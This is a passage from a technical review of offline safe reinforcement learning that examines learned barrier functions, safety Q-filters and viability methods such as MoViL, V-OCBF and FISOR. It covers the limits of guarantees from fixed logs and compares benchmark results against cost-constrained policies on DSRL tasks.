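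The filter leaves a proposed action alone if its Q is above a threshold, and otherwise switches to the action with the highest Q. The safety proof uses a threshold of zero and applies only to the exact Q. With learned values, Sue and colleagues raise the threshold until the filter works. On a simulated Dubins car, a parameter search gave a threshold of 67.38. With that threshold, the filtered policy had no violations and an average return of 7.1, compared with 2.8 for a standard constrained method that was equally safe. Without a filter, the return was 46.4, but only 1.7% of episodes were safe.

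Their test on a soft robotic limb comes closer to the offline setting. They recorded random movements, fitted a simulator to the recordings and trained the filter in the simulator. The simulator's typical error was about 15°, half the 30° limit set for the limb. The real limb stayed within that limit only with a threshold of 90, which made the filter very conservative. They could find that threshold by testing on the limb, whereas a learner with only a log would have to guess it.

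Switching abruptly to the safest action is also unpleasant for a human driver. Q alone is enough for a gentler filter, because its maximum over actions is the barrier value of the current state. Requiring Q(x, u) ≥ (1 − α) max over u' of Q(x, u') enforces the discrete-time invariance condition without predicting x'. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that combines a learned Q with a barrier condition. When 83 people tried it in a realistic racing simulator, it improved safety and satisfaction compared with no assistance. Compared with a filter that overrides the driver at the last moment, it gave drivers a stronger sense of control and was at least as robust. Oh and colleagues learned Q by interacting freely with the simulator.

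### Proving that a learned Q is valid

In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) check the trained network instead of adding a margin for an unknown error. Whenever Q(x, u) ≥ 0, the current state x must satisfy the constraint and some action u' at the next state x' must have Q(x', u') ≥ 0. An optimization program searches the whole space of states and actions for a counterexample. They retrain the network on any counterexample it finds and search again. If the program proves that none exists, the filter is valid everywhere in that space.

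Repeated retraining tends to shrink the safe set until it is empty. With an ordinary network, the verified set was empty on all four simulated systems. Li and colleagues instead multiply the outputs of two networks, one that takes only the state as input and one that takes both state and action. This product imitates the term L_g B(x)u, in which the effect of the action depends on the state. With this design, the verified safe sets ranged in size from 0.47 to 0.69 on the paper's scale.

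The filter runs without a dynamics model, but the proof needs one, because the search has to compute the next state x' for every state and action. With only a fixed dataset, the search would have to use a fitted model, and the proof would then apply to that model instead of the real system. The networks were also small, with 32 units per hidden layer.

### MoViL's action check

MoViL, with its state sets described in the last section, was designed for a fixed log. Once the sets are final, Wang and Zhang train two classifiers on the logged state-action pairs, using the same kind of 0/1 labels as for the sets. An action passes if both classifiers score it at least 0.99.

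The proposed actions come from a policy that imitates the best 20% of the low-cost trajectories. If a proposal fails the check, the system generates nine random variations of it, and a cost critic picks the action with the lowest predicted cost from these nine and the original. The chosen action doesn't have to pass the check, so it may be one that the classifiers would reject. The critic's predictions are also calculated as if the behaviour policy takes over afterwards, which could make a recoverable state look unrecoverable or favour an action that works well only when followed by that policy.

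The check still helped on eight simulated robot tasks. The imitating policy alone had the highest reward, but its average cost was close to the limit. Always taking the action with the lowest predicted cost reduced both reward and cost. The full method had the lowest cost of the three and much more reward than the version that always minimized cost, perhaps because it interferes only when a proposed action looks unsafe.

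Even a threshold of 0.99 allows many errors over a long run. If each accepted action had a 99% chance of keeping the system in the set, the system would stay there for 200 steps only 13% of the time. If transitions are deterministic, the score reflects the classifier's confidence rather than randomness in the environment.

### One logged action per state

With a fixed log, condition 3 is the main difficulty because it covers every action that Q accepts, while a log usually contains the outcome of only one action in each state. The bound |Q̂ − Q| ≤ ε also has to hold for all actions, and the errors on logged state-action pairs don't bound the errors on other pairs.

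Suppose that in one logged drive, the car coasted into the wall from 25 m away at 20 m/s. The network learns that coasting there is unsafe, but it has no data on full braking and might return +3 for it. The maximum in the Bellman target would spread this error to earlier states. At run time, the filter would accept full braking at 25 m, even though the crash is already unavoidable.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes this bias and, like FISOR, replaces the search over all actions with an expectile over logged ones. This protects the training targets from the bias but not the filter, which still has to evaluate whatever action the controller proposes and search for a replacement if that action fails.

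*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a state-action filter online and regularly lets its safest policy control the system, so that Q is trained on the results of the actions it recommends. This can't be done with a fixed log, but the experiment gives some idea of how much it matters. Without this step, the share of safe episodes on a simple simulated system fell from 100% to 83.9%, though the spread suggests that one of the three training runs failed badly and the other two did not. On a simulated car, the share fell from 100% to 97.7%.

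Zhang and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing the corrected action with the same learned Q. On the simulated car, a network trained to make small corrections was safe in every episode, while sampling 1,025 actions and taking the closest acceptable one was safe in 96.9% of episodes. Sampling may have done worse because a wider search is more likely to find an action that Q overrates. The driving policy was also trained alongside the correction network, which could explain some of the difference.

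MoViL reduces the problem by considering only actions close to those in the log. The classifiers then rarely have to evaluate actions unlike their training data, but the system can't brake fully if no driver in the log did. Training Q to give low scores to unlogged actions, as conservative Q-learning does with rewards, has the same drawback, because the filter would reject full braking even when nothing else could prevent a crash.

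### What a fitted model does better

A filter with fitted control-affine dynamics can evaluate actions that are not in the log, because its model assumes that an action's effect in a given state is proportional to the action's size. If the log contains brake commands u between 0 and 0.3 that vary independently of the state, the model can learn that deceleration is 6u, which is correct up to full braking. An error of 0.1 m/s² at u = 0.3 grows to 0.33 m/s² at u = 1, which a margin can cover. An unrestricted network for Q could return almost anything at u = 1 because that action is outside the logged range.

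*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the need for a control-affine model as the main limitation of QP filters. When the dataset covers only a narrow range of actions, however, the model's assumption that the state's rate of change is linear in the action also supplies information that the data lack. This assumption can be wrong, as when a sharp turn makes a car skid, but an engineer can often judge whether it is reasonable for a given machine.

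A state-action barrier can use the same kind of assumption. For the car with steps of 0.1 seconds,

B(x') = B(x) − 0.1v + (0.1v + 0.03)u − 0.03u²

This is a concave quadratic function of u, the same form that He and colleagues chose in 2023 to make their filter fast. A Q of this form fitted to gentle braking could extrapolate correctly to full braking without predicting the next state. The same paper warns that the restriction can increase the learning error and that a barrier of this form may not exist if the system isn't control-affine.

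The vehicle comparison used uniformly sampled actions, so both filters had data on every kind of action. It therefore doesn't show which filter is better when the dataset covers only a narrow range of actions. Repeating it with the brake and steering limited to a small part of their range would test whether the state-action filter still performs better.

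## What can a finite dataset guarantee?

Papers on learned barriers make three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the invariance condition holds at the samples, which anyone can check by evaluating B on them. The second is that it holds at every state in the safe set, including those between the samples. The third is that the deployed system stays safe, which also requires the system to start inside the set and the filter to find, at every step, an action that actually satisfies the condition.

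In their vehicle experiment, He and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to extend their conditions from the training samples to continuous sets. The inequality requires independent samples, but these came from 10,000 trajectories of 200 steps each and had already been used for training. Even fresh, independent samples could only show that the conditions hold for most states and actions, whereas the paper's guarantee of error-to-state safety needs them to hold for all.

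The difference matters because a filter intervenes only near the edge of the safe set. If the condition fails at only 0.1% of states, but those states all lie near the edge, the filtered system may reach them often.

### Filling the gaps between samples

Robey and colleagues proved that a condition checked at samples can hold everywhere in a region. For a logged state xᵢ and action uᵢ, let

q(x) = ∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)uᵢ) + κ(B(x))

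This is the left side of the invariance condition at a nearby state x if the controller repeats the logged action there. The proof has three premises:

1. Every state in the region is within a distance ε of some logged state.
2. q changes by at most L per unit of distance. L is called a Lipschitz constant.
3. At every logged state, q is at least γ, a margin no smaller than Lε.

Between samples, q can then fall by at most Lε, so q(x) ≥ γ − Lε ≥ 0. The action logged at the nearest sample therefore satisfies the condition at x, which is all a CBF requires. The same reasoning applied to B shows that B is negative throughout the artificial unsafe layer around the data, so the safe set cannot extend past that layer.

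Suppose one entry for the car records a distance of 40 m, a speed of 20 m/s and a brake setting of 0.9. With B = d − v²/12 and κ(B) equal to B per second, q is 4.67 at that entry. Its slope nearby is at most 3.8 if a metre and a metre per second count as equal distances, so the same brake setting works at every state within 1.2 units. An entry at 33.3 m and the same speed with full braking has q = 0, so it covers only its own state. The argument therefore fails for a barrier that needs all of the available control at its edge. With the more cautious barrier d − v²/8, full braking at the edge gives q = 10 at this speed, and each such entry covers a radius of almost 2.

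In their two-dimensional test, Robey and colleagues placed samples within about 0.017 of every state in the region and used a margin of 0.01, so L could be at most 0.6. They used the slope of q at each sample as the local Lipschitz constant. This is a close estimate over such short distances, but the proof strictly requires the steepest slope anywhere in the neighbourhood.

They also chose the samples to cover the region, which ordinary trajectories would not do. B had to rise from −0.3 in the unsafe layer to 0.1 at the inner samples, and the proof allowed a slope of at most 9, so the two had to be at least 0.044 apart. Around a single isolated trajectory, the unsafe layer would begin only 0.017 away, so B could not become positive there and the theorem would give no guarantee.

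### The price of coverage

A grid with a spacing of 0.1 on a unit cube has ten points along each axis. A Dubins car can be described with three state variables, so its grid has 1,000 points. Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, has 11 state variables, so its grid has 10¹¹ points. A dataset of a million transitions would have one transition for every 100,000 points in Hopper's grid.

The grid also leaves some points further from the nearest sample in higher dimensions. If each sample sits at the centre of its cell, the corners are 0.087 away in three dimensions and 0.166 away in eleven. Reducing that distance to 0.087 in eleven dimensions would take about 10¹⁴ points.

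Robey and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth but expect demonstrations to stay in a small part of the state space. That shrinks the region the data must cover but doesn't change the exponent. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, regard grid-based guarantees as suited mainly to simulators, because they require starting the system at each grid point and trying chosen inputs. If a fixed dataset has no data in some grid cells, no new data can be collected to fill them.

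Knowing the system's structure can replace much of this data. Samari and colleagues describe monotone systems, in which trajectories keep the order of their starting states. For example, if more distance and less speed never make stopping harder, one logged stop from 40 m at 20 m/s shows that every state at least 40 m away and no faster than 20 m/s is viable. For some other classes of system, a single trajectory is enough if its inputs vary sufficiently. In both cases, an engineer has to know that the system belongs to the class.

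### How steep are unknown dynamics?

The discrete-time condition seems to avoid the need for a model, since anyone can compute B(x') − (1 − α)B(x) from a logged transition. But extending it to nearby states still requires a Lipschitz constant. Let F(x, u) be the unknown next state. If B changes by at most L_B per unit of distance and F by at most L_F per unit of distance in x, the expression changes by at most

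L_B(L_F + 1 − α)

Computing L_B exactly is NP-hard, but the learner can inspect the neural network it belongs to and compute an upper bound. For the continuous-time condition, the learner also has to bound how quickly the network's gradient changes. In 2020, Robey and colleagues knew of no general method for this except sampling after training. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) compute guaranteed bounds on the gradient over whole regions.

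L_F is a property of the system, and logged data gives only partial information about it. A Lipschitz constant is a function's steepest slope anywhere, so incomplete samples can give only a lower confidence bound on it, not an upper bound, as *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) adds that the constant becomes harder to estimate from random samples as the number of dimensions grows.

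*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) offers a probabilistic guarantee instead. With (1/η) ln(1/δ) random samples, the estimated slope limit fails for less than a fraction η of new samples, with confidence 1 − δ. About 300 samples are enough for η = 1% and 95% confidence. But if 0.5% of the road is icy, and the car's maximum deceleration drops from 6 to 1 m/s² within a metre, the guarantee can hold even when the estimate does not reflect the ice at all, because 0.5% is below the 1% allowed.

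He et al. question whether anyone can obtain a usefully tight constant for unknown dynamics. An engineer may be able to derive one from the tyres, mass and brake strength, but the guarantee then depends on physics as well as the logged data.

### What MoViL's theorem promises

MoViL comes with a theorem designed for fixed logs. Kₖ is again the true set of states from which the system can stay safe for k more steps, and K̂ₖ is the set that MoViL learns in round k. Let C be a set of violation-free states in which the behaviour policy always has a probability of at least p of taking an action that keeps the system in C. Wang and Zhang prove that, for every k,

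C ⊆ K̂ₖ ⊆ Kₖ

MoViL therefore keeps every state in C and excludes every state from which a violation within k steps is unavoidable. The theorem assumes deterministic transitions and a bounded classifier error. If the classifier overestimates the share of good successors by at most e₊ and underestimates it by at most e₋, the threshold θ for keeping a state must satisfy

e₊ < θ ≤ p − e₋

The proof goes round by round. If no action leads from a state into the previous set, the true share is zero, so the estimate is at most e₊ and the state is removed. For a state in C, the estimate is at least p − e₋, so the state stays.

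Suppose the drivers choose the brake at random between 0 and 1 in every state, and θ is 10%, as in the paper. One choice in ten is 0.9 or more, so C can contain every state from which a brake of 0.9 is enough to stop. At 20 m/s, these are the states at least 37.0 m away. If the classifier may underestimate the share by five percentage points, p must be 15%, and the guaranteed distance grows to 39.2 m. With full braking, the car can stop from 33.3 m, but the theorem does not establish whether MoViL keeps the states between that distance and the guaranteed one. To guarantee those as well, the drivers would have to brake fully with substantial probability, because only full braking stops the car from 33.3 m. The Dubins car log came close to meeting this requirement because it contained extreme steering commands.

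Determinism is a reasonable assumption for some simulators but not for a wet road, where a dangerous state can look safe by chance. The bound on classifier error is harder to justify. It must hold at every state in the previous set, and the first set contains every violation-free state, including those no driver visited. Held-out data can measure the average error on familiar states but can't bound the error on unfamiliar ones. The theorem therefore assumes that the classifier is accurate between and beyond the samples, which is much of what a user would want it to prove.

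Even if all the premises hold, the theorem concerns sets of states rather than the controller. Training stops after at most 100 rounds on the benchmark tasks, and a state that survives 100 rounds could still lead to an unavoidable crash at step 101. The theorem also doesn't cover the separate action classifiers that the controller relies on, or the cost critic it uses as a fallback.

### The safe action that nobody tried

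A log can also lack the one fact that determines whether a state is safe. Suppose a driver comes round a bend to a fallen tree and can either brake or swerve onto the verge. If every driver in the log braked and hit the tree, the log doesn't show whether swerving would have avoided a crash.

Suppose every driver in the log who reached a certain state braked and crashed, and none swerved onto the verge. The state is viable if the verge is firm enough to swerve onto safely, but doomed if it hides a ditch that would also cause a crash. The log is identical in both cases, so any algorithm that uses only the log must give the same answer in both and be wrong in one of them. More data from the same drivers would not help, because they would brake again.

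MoViL would remove the state because the logged share of good successors is zero. Removal is cautious, and the theorem allows it because p is also zero there. But if the verge is firm, removing the state would leave the controller with no basis for preferring swerving, the only action that avoids the crash.

### What V-OCBF proves

Tayal and colleagues claim one-step forward invariance for V-OCBF, meaning that if the system is in the safe set and the filter enforces the condition, the next state is also in the set. Their claim assumes that B is exact and that the filter knows L_f B and L_g B exactly. Under those assumptions, the same argument could apply at every later step.

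The training method departs from the first assumption by design. Because it uses a discount and an expectile, it would not generally produce the exact barrier even with unlimited data and a perfect fit. The filter also has a slack variable, so it does not always enforce the condition.

Tayal and colleagues describe their learned barrier as "not a formally verified certificate" and its guarantees as empirical. They also say they did not train it to withstand worst-case disturbances or model errors. They propose Lipschitz-based verification and conformal prediction as future work.

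### Formal verification needs a model

Verification requires a proof covering every state rather than checks at individual states. Vertovec and colleagues divide the state space into simplices (triangles in two dimensions and their equivalents in higher ones). Over each simplex, they compute linear upper and lower bounds on B, its gradient and the dynamics, and combine them into bounds on the invariance condition. If the lower bound is high enough, the condition holds throughout the simplex. If the upper bound is too low, they have found a counterexample. Otherwise, they split the simplex along its longest edge and try again.

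The method certified all six test barriers. The easiest took 1.7 seconds and 1,432 regions, while the hardest took 36 minutes and about three million regions. An older type of solver needed more than ten minutes for the easiest.

Their problem statement assumes known dynamics, but the method also accepts a neural network as the dynamics, so someone with only a log could fit a model and verify a barrier against it. In the earlier example of a model that overestimates the car's brakes, verification would correctly approve B = d − v²/16 for the model, but the real car would still hit the wall. Extending the proof to the real car would require a bound on the model's error at every state, which again depends on how steep the unknown dynamics are.

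Verification against a good simulator is still worthwhile because it finds errors that remain after training. Li and colleagues' plots of their state-action filters on four small systems show that, before verification, the filters classified parts of the forbidden region as safe on all four. Retraining on counterexamples removed these errors.

### What held-out drives and test episodes show

Statistical guarantees need neither equations of motion nor Lipschitz constants, but they allow exceptions. The scenario approach, which Samari and colleagues describe, bounds the probability that a condition fails on a new sample, with a stated confidence. It typically requires independent samples, each from a separate trajectory. Suppose the barrier inequality holds at every transition in 1,000 logged drives held back from training. Then, with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of new drives by the same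 drivers would violate the inequality. Even if each drive has 100 transitions, the sample size is still 1,000, because successive transitions are nearly identical.

Conformal prediction can also set a warning threshold for B. Given 99 independent crashes that the learner did not use for training, we can record the highest value of B in the last second before each impact and set the threshold to the fifth-highest of these values. The chance that B exceeds this threshold in the last second before the next such crash is then at most 5%. This bound is an average over possible calibration sets, so the chance can be higher than 5% for an unlucky set of 99 crashes. The bound also requires the next crash to come from the same distribution, and a filter changes which crashes happen.

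Testing the deployed policy addresses safety most directly. If each episode fails with probability p, the probability of no failures in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence, roughly 3/n:

| Episodes without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
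| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Wang and Zhang ran 60 episodes per benchmark task, so even a perfect record would be compatible with a failure rate of one in 21. Those episodes were split evenly between three separately trained policies, so a perfect record for any one policy would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Rounding can also hide failures. The cost limit is 10, so a reported normalized cost of 0.00 means a total cost below 3 over the 60 episodes, which allows for two violations if each violation has a cost of 1.

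A test with some failures also gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Tayal and colleagues report 98.28% safe episodes in the obstacle-avoidance task, which is about nine failures in 500 episodes. The corresponding bound is about 3.1%.

These bounds apply only to the tested policy, on the same system, with the same distribution of starting states and the same episode length. A car tested from 60 m away may fail much more often from 35 m. Replacing the controller behind the filter also requires a new test, even though filters are meant to work with any controller. If the designer tries several thresholds on the same episodes and keeps the one with no failures, the bound no longer holds, and the designer has to test the chosen threshold on new episodes.

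The log records only what happened under the behaviour policy, so someone has to run the new policy to collect these episodes. On a real car, a failed episode may be a crash.

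## How do barrier methods compare with cost critics on offline benchmarks?

Most comparisons between barrier methods and cost critics use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a public collection of logs and simulated tasks by Zuxin Liu and colleagues. Researchers train each method on the log for a task, then run the resulting policy in the simulator, where they can count failures without real crashes.

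### Tasks, logs and scores

The tasks come from three simulators. In Safety-Gymnasium, some robots earn reward for moving forwards but must stay below a speed limit, and simulated cars navigate among hazards. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, a ball, car, drone or ant either runs along a corridor or moves around a circle. Leaving the permitted area adds cost, as does speeding in the corridor. MetaDrive simulates road driving with three levels of road difficulty and three traffic densities, and adds cost for collisions and leaving the road.

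The logs mix safe trajectories with many unsafe ones. Those for the speed-limit tasks range in size from 249,000 transitions for the half-cheetah to 2.12 million for a two-legged walker. When Keswani and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the whole log, it exceeded the cost budget on all 26 tasks they tried.

DSRL scores a policy by its total reward R and total cost C per episode:

normalized reward = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

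normalized cost = C / budget

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest episode rewards in the log, so a policy has a negative score if its reward is below R_min. A policy counts as safe if its average normalized cost is at most 1.

Cost budgets differ between papers, so the same normalized cost can correspond to different raw costs. Tabbara and Sibai use a budget of 20, and Wang and Zhang use 10. Keswani and colleagues use 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two simulators. A normalized cost of 0.5 can mean 10, 5 or 2.5 units of cost per episode. In the speed-limit tasks, one unit is one time step spent above the limit.

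### How the cost-based methods work

BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian each add a cost critic to an existing offline algorithm. BCQ uses a generative model to propose actions like those in the log, then adjusts them slightly. BEAR trains a policy directly but penalizes it for leaving the range of logged actions. In both, a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, converts cost into lost reward. The policy maximizes

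expected reward − λ(expected cost − budget)

Training raises λ while the estimated cost is above the budget and lowers it when the estimate is below. At λ = 4, an extra unit of expected cost improves the training objective only if it comes with more than 4 extra units of reward. The method works only if the cost critic is accurate. Suppose the budget is 10 and the critic predicts a cost of 8 for a policy whose true cost is 30. Training then lowers λ when it should raise it.

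CPQ (constraints-penalized Q-learning) trains its cost critic to assign high costs to unsafe actions and to actions outside the dataset, and uses the critic to screen actions while improving the policy. The high costs for actions outside the dataset resemble the conservative CBF's penalty on unfamiliar states. Tayal and colleagues warn that such artificial costs can distort the learned values and make them generalize poorly.

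COptiDICE estimates how much more or less often an improved policy would visit each logged state-action pair than the behaviour policy did. If the new policy would make a risky overtaking manoeuvre half as often, the costs recorded for that manoeuvre count half as much. COptiDICE sets these weights to maximize reward within the cost budget, then extracts a policy from the reweighted log.

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) treats control as sequence prediction. It predicts the next action from the recent history, a target reward and a target cost. The user sets both targets at run time, for example a high reward and a cost of 10, but no mechanism forces the robot to meet them.

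### Filters on cost-constrained policies

A safety filter can correct any controller, including a cost-constrained policy. Tabbara and Sibai tested this on Swimmer and Hopper, two simulated robots with speed limits. They combined their conservative CBF, which scores unfamiliar states lower, with five policies and compared it with other learned filters. They trained three barriers with each method and evaluated each barrier in 20 runs. The table gives normalized scores for Swimmer.

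| Policy | Cost, no filter | Cost, plain neural CBF | Cost, conservative CBF | Reward, no filter | Reward, conservative CBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, whole log | 2.26 | 5.05 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Cloning, safe trajectories only | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| COptiDICE | 1.65 | 1.40 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 2.82 | 4.69 | 1.40 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
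| Average | 1.49 | 2.34 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.30 |

The conservative filter brought COptiDICE well within the budget with almost no loss of reward. It halved the cost of BCQ-Lagrangian, but the policy remained unsafe.

Some filters did worse than no filter on Swimmer, where the plain neural CBF raised the average cost from 1.49 to 2.34 and the in-distribution barrier raised it to 5.1. With that barrier, COptiDICE's cost rose from 1.65 to 11.75, while its reward nearly doubled to 0.57. Swimmer is rewarded for moving forward, so the filter was probably making the robot swim faster when it should have slowed it down. On Hopper, the plain CBF reduced the average cost from 0.74 to 0.39, close to the conservative CBF's 0.31. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that filtering takes Swimmer further from the logged states than it takes Hopper.

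The strongest competitor in the table is cloning only the safe trajectories, which uses neither a filter nor a cost critic. It had a cost of 0.12 and a reward of 0.43, which is both safer and higher in reward than cloning the whole log and adding the conservative filter. On Hopper, it had a cost of 0.03 and a reward of 0.57, the highest reward of any policy there, with or without the conservative CBF filter. When a log contains many good, safe trajectories, selecting them may matter more than the choice between a barrier and a cost critic.

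The results may also overstate how well the filters perform. Tabbara and Sibai report the best hyperparameters for each of the three barriers and the best checkpoints from training. If they chose these by running the robot, someone with only logged data could not do the same. The ranking of individual pairs is unstable. In an ablation, they let one term of the conservative penalty raise the barrier's value at logged next states, which they consider a mistake. COptiDICE on Swimmer then did better on both measures, with a cost of 0.05 and a reward of 0.39, although the average cost across policies rose to 0.82.

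### V-OCBF against cost-constrained policies

Tayal and colleagues also compared V-OCBF with several complete policies on the Dubins car task described earlier. V-OCBF's filter corrected the actions of a policy cloned from the logged data. The results come from 500 episodes and five seeds.

| Method | Safe episodes | Episode reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, whole log | 48.92% | 20.5 |
| BEAR-Lagrangian | 65.12% | 13.9 |
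| COptiDICE | 68.91% | 15.3 |
| Cloning with conservative CBF | 93.56% | 49.7 |
| FISOR | 95.78% | 52.3 |
| Cloning with V-OCBF | 98.28% | 54.9 |

The gap between the cost-based methods and the others is large, and every method based on a barrier or reachability also earned more reward. Some of that extra reward comes from avoiding crashes, because the car stops earning reward when it collides.

The cost-based methods are also at a disadvantage because the log contains uniformly random steering, which was not chosen to avoid the obstacle or reach the goal. BEAR-Lagrangian is designed to stay close to this poor behaviour. V-OCBF starts from a clone of the same random driving, but its filter can impose a sharp turn whenever the barrier requires one. V-OCBF also trains on the exact distance to the obstacle instead of a cost flag.

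Tayal and colleagues ran a wider comparison on a boat that had to pass two round obstacles in a river. The current reaches twice the boat's top speed in midstream, so the boat cannot stop there. This task tests foresight much better than a speed limit does, because a boat drifting straight towards the centre of the upper obstacle, which has a radius of 0.4, can no longer get round it once it is within about 0.3 units of the edge.

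V-OCBF was safe in 97.6% of episodes, compared with 88.4% for a plain neural CBF, 87.9% for COptiDICE and 85.8% for FISOR. The other cost-based methods did worse, with 71.7% for BEAR-Lagrangian, 69.9% for CDT and 54.1% for CPQ. COptiDICE, which is also cost-based, did about as well as the plain neural CBF and slightly better than FISOR, so barrier and reachability methods do not always beat cost-based ones, even on a task that requires looking ahead.

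Tayal and colleagues report that V-OCBF had the fewest violations on each of five Safety-Gymnasium robots with speed limits, with FISOR close behind. They show the baseline results only in a plot, but a later paper by three of the same authors gives numbers for V-OCBF and most of the baselines.

### What does near-zero cost do to reward?

That paper, by Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026), in *EpiFlow*, looks for the highest reward a policy can earn without ever violating the constraint. For each state x and reward target z, it defines

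V(x, z) = max over policies of min{future reward − z, smallest future safety margin}

Later rewards and margins are discounted, which does not change the sign of a margin. V is at least zero only if some policy can both earn z and stay safe. If the best possible reward from a state is 10 but the best safe reward is 7, V is at least zero for z = 7 and negative for z = 8. EpiFlow searches for the largest z for which V is at least zero and trains the policy to achieve it.

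V follows a recursion like a barrier's, with the reward target z updated at each step to z' = (z − r)/γ, where r is the reward just earned. Because reward enters the recursion only through this update, a network trained on limited data tends to learn a pure safety value that doesn't depend on z. To counter this, EpiFlow separately learns the best unconstrained reward and the best safety margin, and penalizes V when V exceeds either the best reward minus z or the best margin.

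The table shows normalized reward followed by normalized cost, with a budget of 10. C2IQL is a cost-based method that conditions on the chosen budget.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Ant | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COptiDICE | 0.61 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 7.90 | 1.00 / 13.30 | 0.68 / 38.70 |
| C2IQL | 1.02 / 25.20 | 0.16 / 3.20 | 1.00 / 9.60 | 0.45 / 33.60 |
| FISOR | 0.77 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.16 | 0.65 / 0.00 | −0.07 / 0.10 |
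| V-OCBF | 0.43 / 0.00 | −0.04 / 0.05 | 0.30 / 0.00 | −0.13 / 0.00 |
| EpiFlow | 0.93 / 0.00 | 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.81 / 0.00 | −0.04 / 0.00 |

V-OCBF almost never broke the limit, but it earned less reward than FISOR on all four robots. On Hopper and Swimmer, it earned less than the worst trajectory in the dataset. Its developers have no obvious reason to understate its performance, so these scores probably reflect a real weakness. A filter that corrects a cloned policy has no term for finding a better way to move after rejecting the original action.

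EpiFlow recovered much of the lost reward at a similar cost. Part of the gain came from its more flexible policy network. When Tayal and colleagues combined that network with FISOR's safety value, the reward on Ant rose from 0.65 to 0.72. EpiFlow's own value function raised it to 0.81.

Even so, EpiFlow's rewards on Hopper and Swimmer are far below the 0.57 and 0.43 that Tabbara and Sibai obtained by cloning safe trajectories. Cloning had about 0.6 violations per episode on Hopper, compared with 0.5 for EpiFlow, and 2.4 on Swimmer, where EpiFlow had almost none. These results come from separate experiments, but the gap in reward is large enough that every such comparison should include safe-trajectory cloning, which the EpiFlow experiments omit.

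Barrier methods compared less favourably with cost critics on Bullet-Safety-Gym. On the four corridor tasks, C2IQL had an average reward of 0.67 and an average normalized cost of 0.08, or less than one unit of cost per episode. EpiFlow and V-OCBF had no cost, but their average rewards were 0.51 and 0.30. If one unit of cost is acceptable, C2IQL is the better choice on three of these four tasks.

### MoViL on 17 tasks

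Wang and Zhang compared MoViL with six other methods on eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and nine MetaDrive tasks. MoViL learns sets of viable states over growing horizons and checks a cloned policy's actions against them. LSPC and GSCO are generative policies that build safety or distribution limits into a latent action space.

| Method | Bullet reward | Bullet cost | MetaDrive reward | MetaDrive cost | Tasks within budget |
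|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 0.57 | 1.71 | 0.64 | 4.37 | 2 |
| CPQ | 0.33 | 3.10 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 13 |
| CDT | 0.73 | 1.41 | 0.44 | 1.18 | 6 |
| LSPC | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 1.09 | 9 |
| GSCO | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 17 |
| FISOR | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 16 |
| MoViL | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 17 |

On the Bullet tasks, MoViL earned almost the same average reward as BCQ-Lagrangian at about a fortieth of the cost, so BCQ-Lagrangian gained almost nothing on average from its violations. A cost critic can also be too cautious. CPQ stayed within the budget on all nine driving tasks, but its rewards were negative, which means that it did worse than the worst logged driver.

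GSCO also met the budget on every task, although it does not learn a viable set. MoViL's advantage over GSCO is mainly its higher reward in MetaDrive.

Much of MoViL's reward probably comes from cloning only the best low-cost trajectories, since the policy trained that way earned the most reward in the ablation described earlier. Wang and Zhang did not apply the viability check to a cost critic's policy, so their results do not show how much the check would help such a policy.

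The check does not seem to need much data. On three tasks, Wang and Zhang trained the viability networks on a quarter of the log, and the scores barely changed. They kept the cloned policy and the cost critic the same, so this test is weak evidence of how the complete method would perform with a small log.

Wang and Zhang cite V-OCBF but do not include it in the comparison. Separate papers report scores for MoViL and V-OCBF on the four corridor tasks, and MoViL's rewards are higher on all of them. However, FISOR, which appears in both papers, earned a reward of 0.45 on the ant's corridor task in one and 0.16 in the other, so differences between the experiments could account for much of the gap between MoViL and V-OCBF.

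### Using the same safety value more aggressively

Keswani and colleagues tested whether a different policy could earn higher rewards using FISOR's safety values. Their method, FOCAL, trains a generative network to reproduce logged actions while shifting them slightly, towards higher reward in states that seem viable and towards less severe violations in the others.

At run time, FOCAL samples several actions, discards those that seem unsafe and takes the remaining one with the highest predicted reward. If all of them seem unsafe, it takes the one that seems safest. Near the edge of the viable set, it samples from a narrower range, so its proposals stay closer to typical logged behaviour.

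Of the eight methods tested on 26 DSRL tasks, only FISOR and FOCAL met the cost budget on every task. In Safety-Gymnasium, FOCAL earned a higher average reward than FISOR (0.47 versus 0.33) at the same average cost of 0.39. On the Bullet tasks, its reward was also higher (0.54 versus 0.39), but so was its cost (0.17 versus 0.10). In MetaDrive, its reward was slightly lower (0.35 versus 0.36) and its cost was higher (0.70 versus 0.25).

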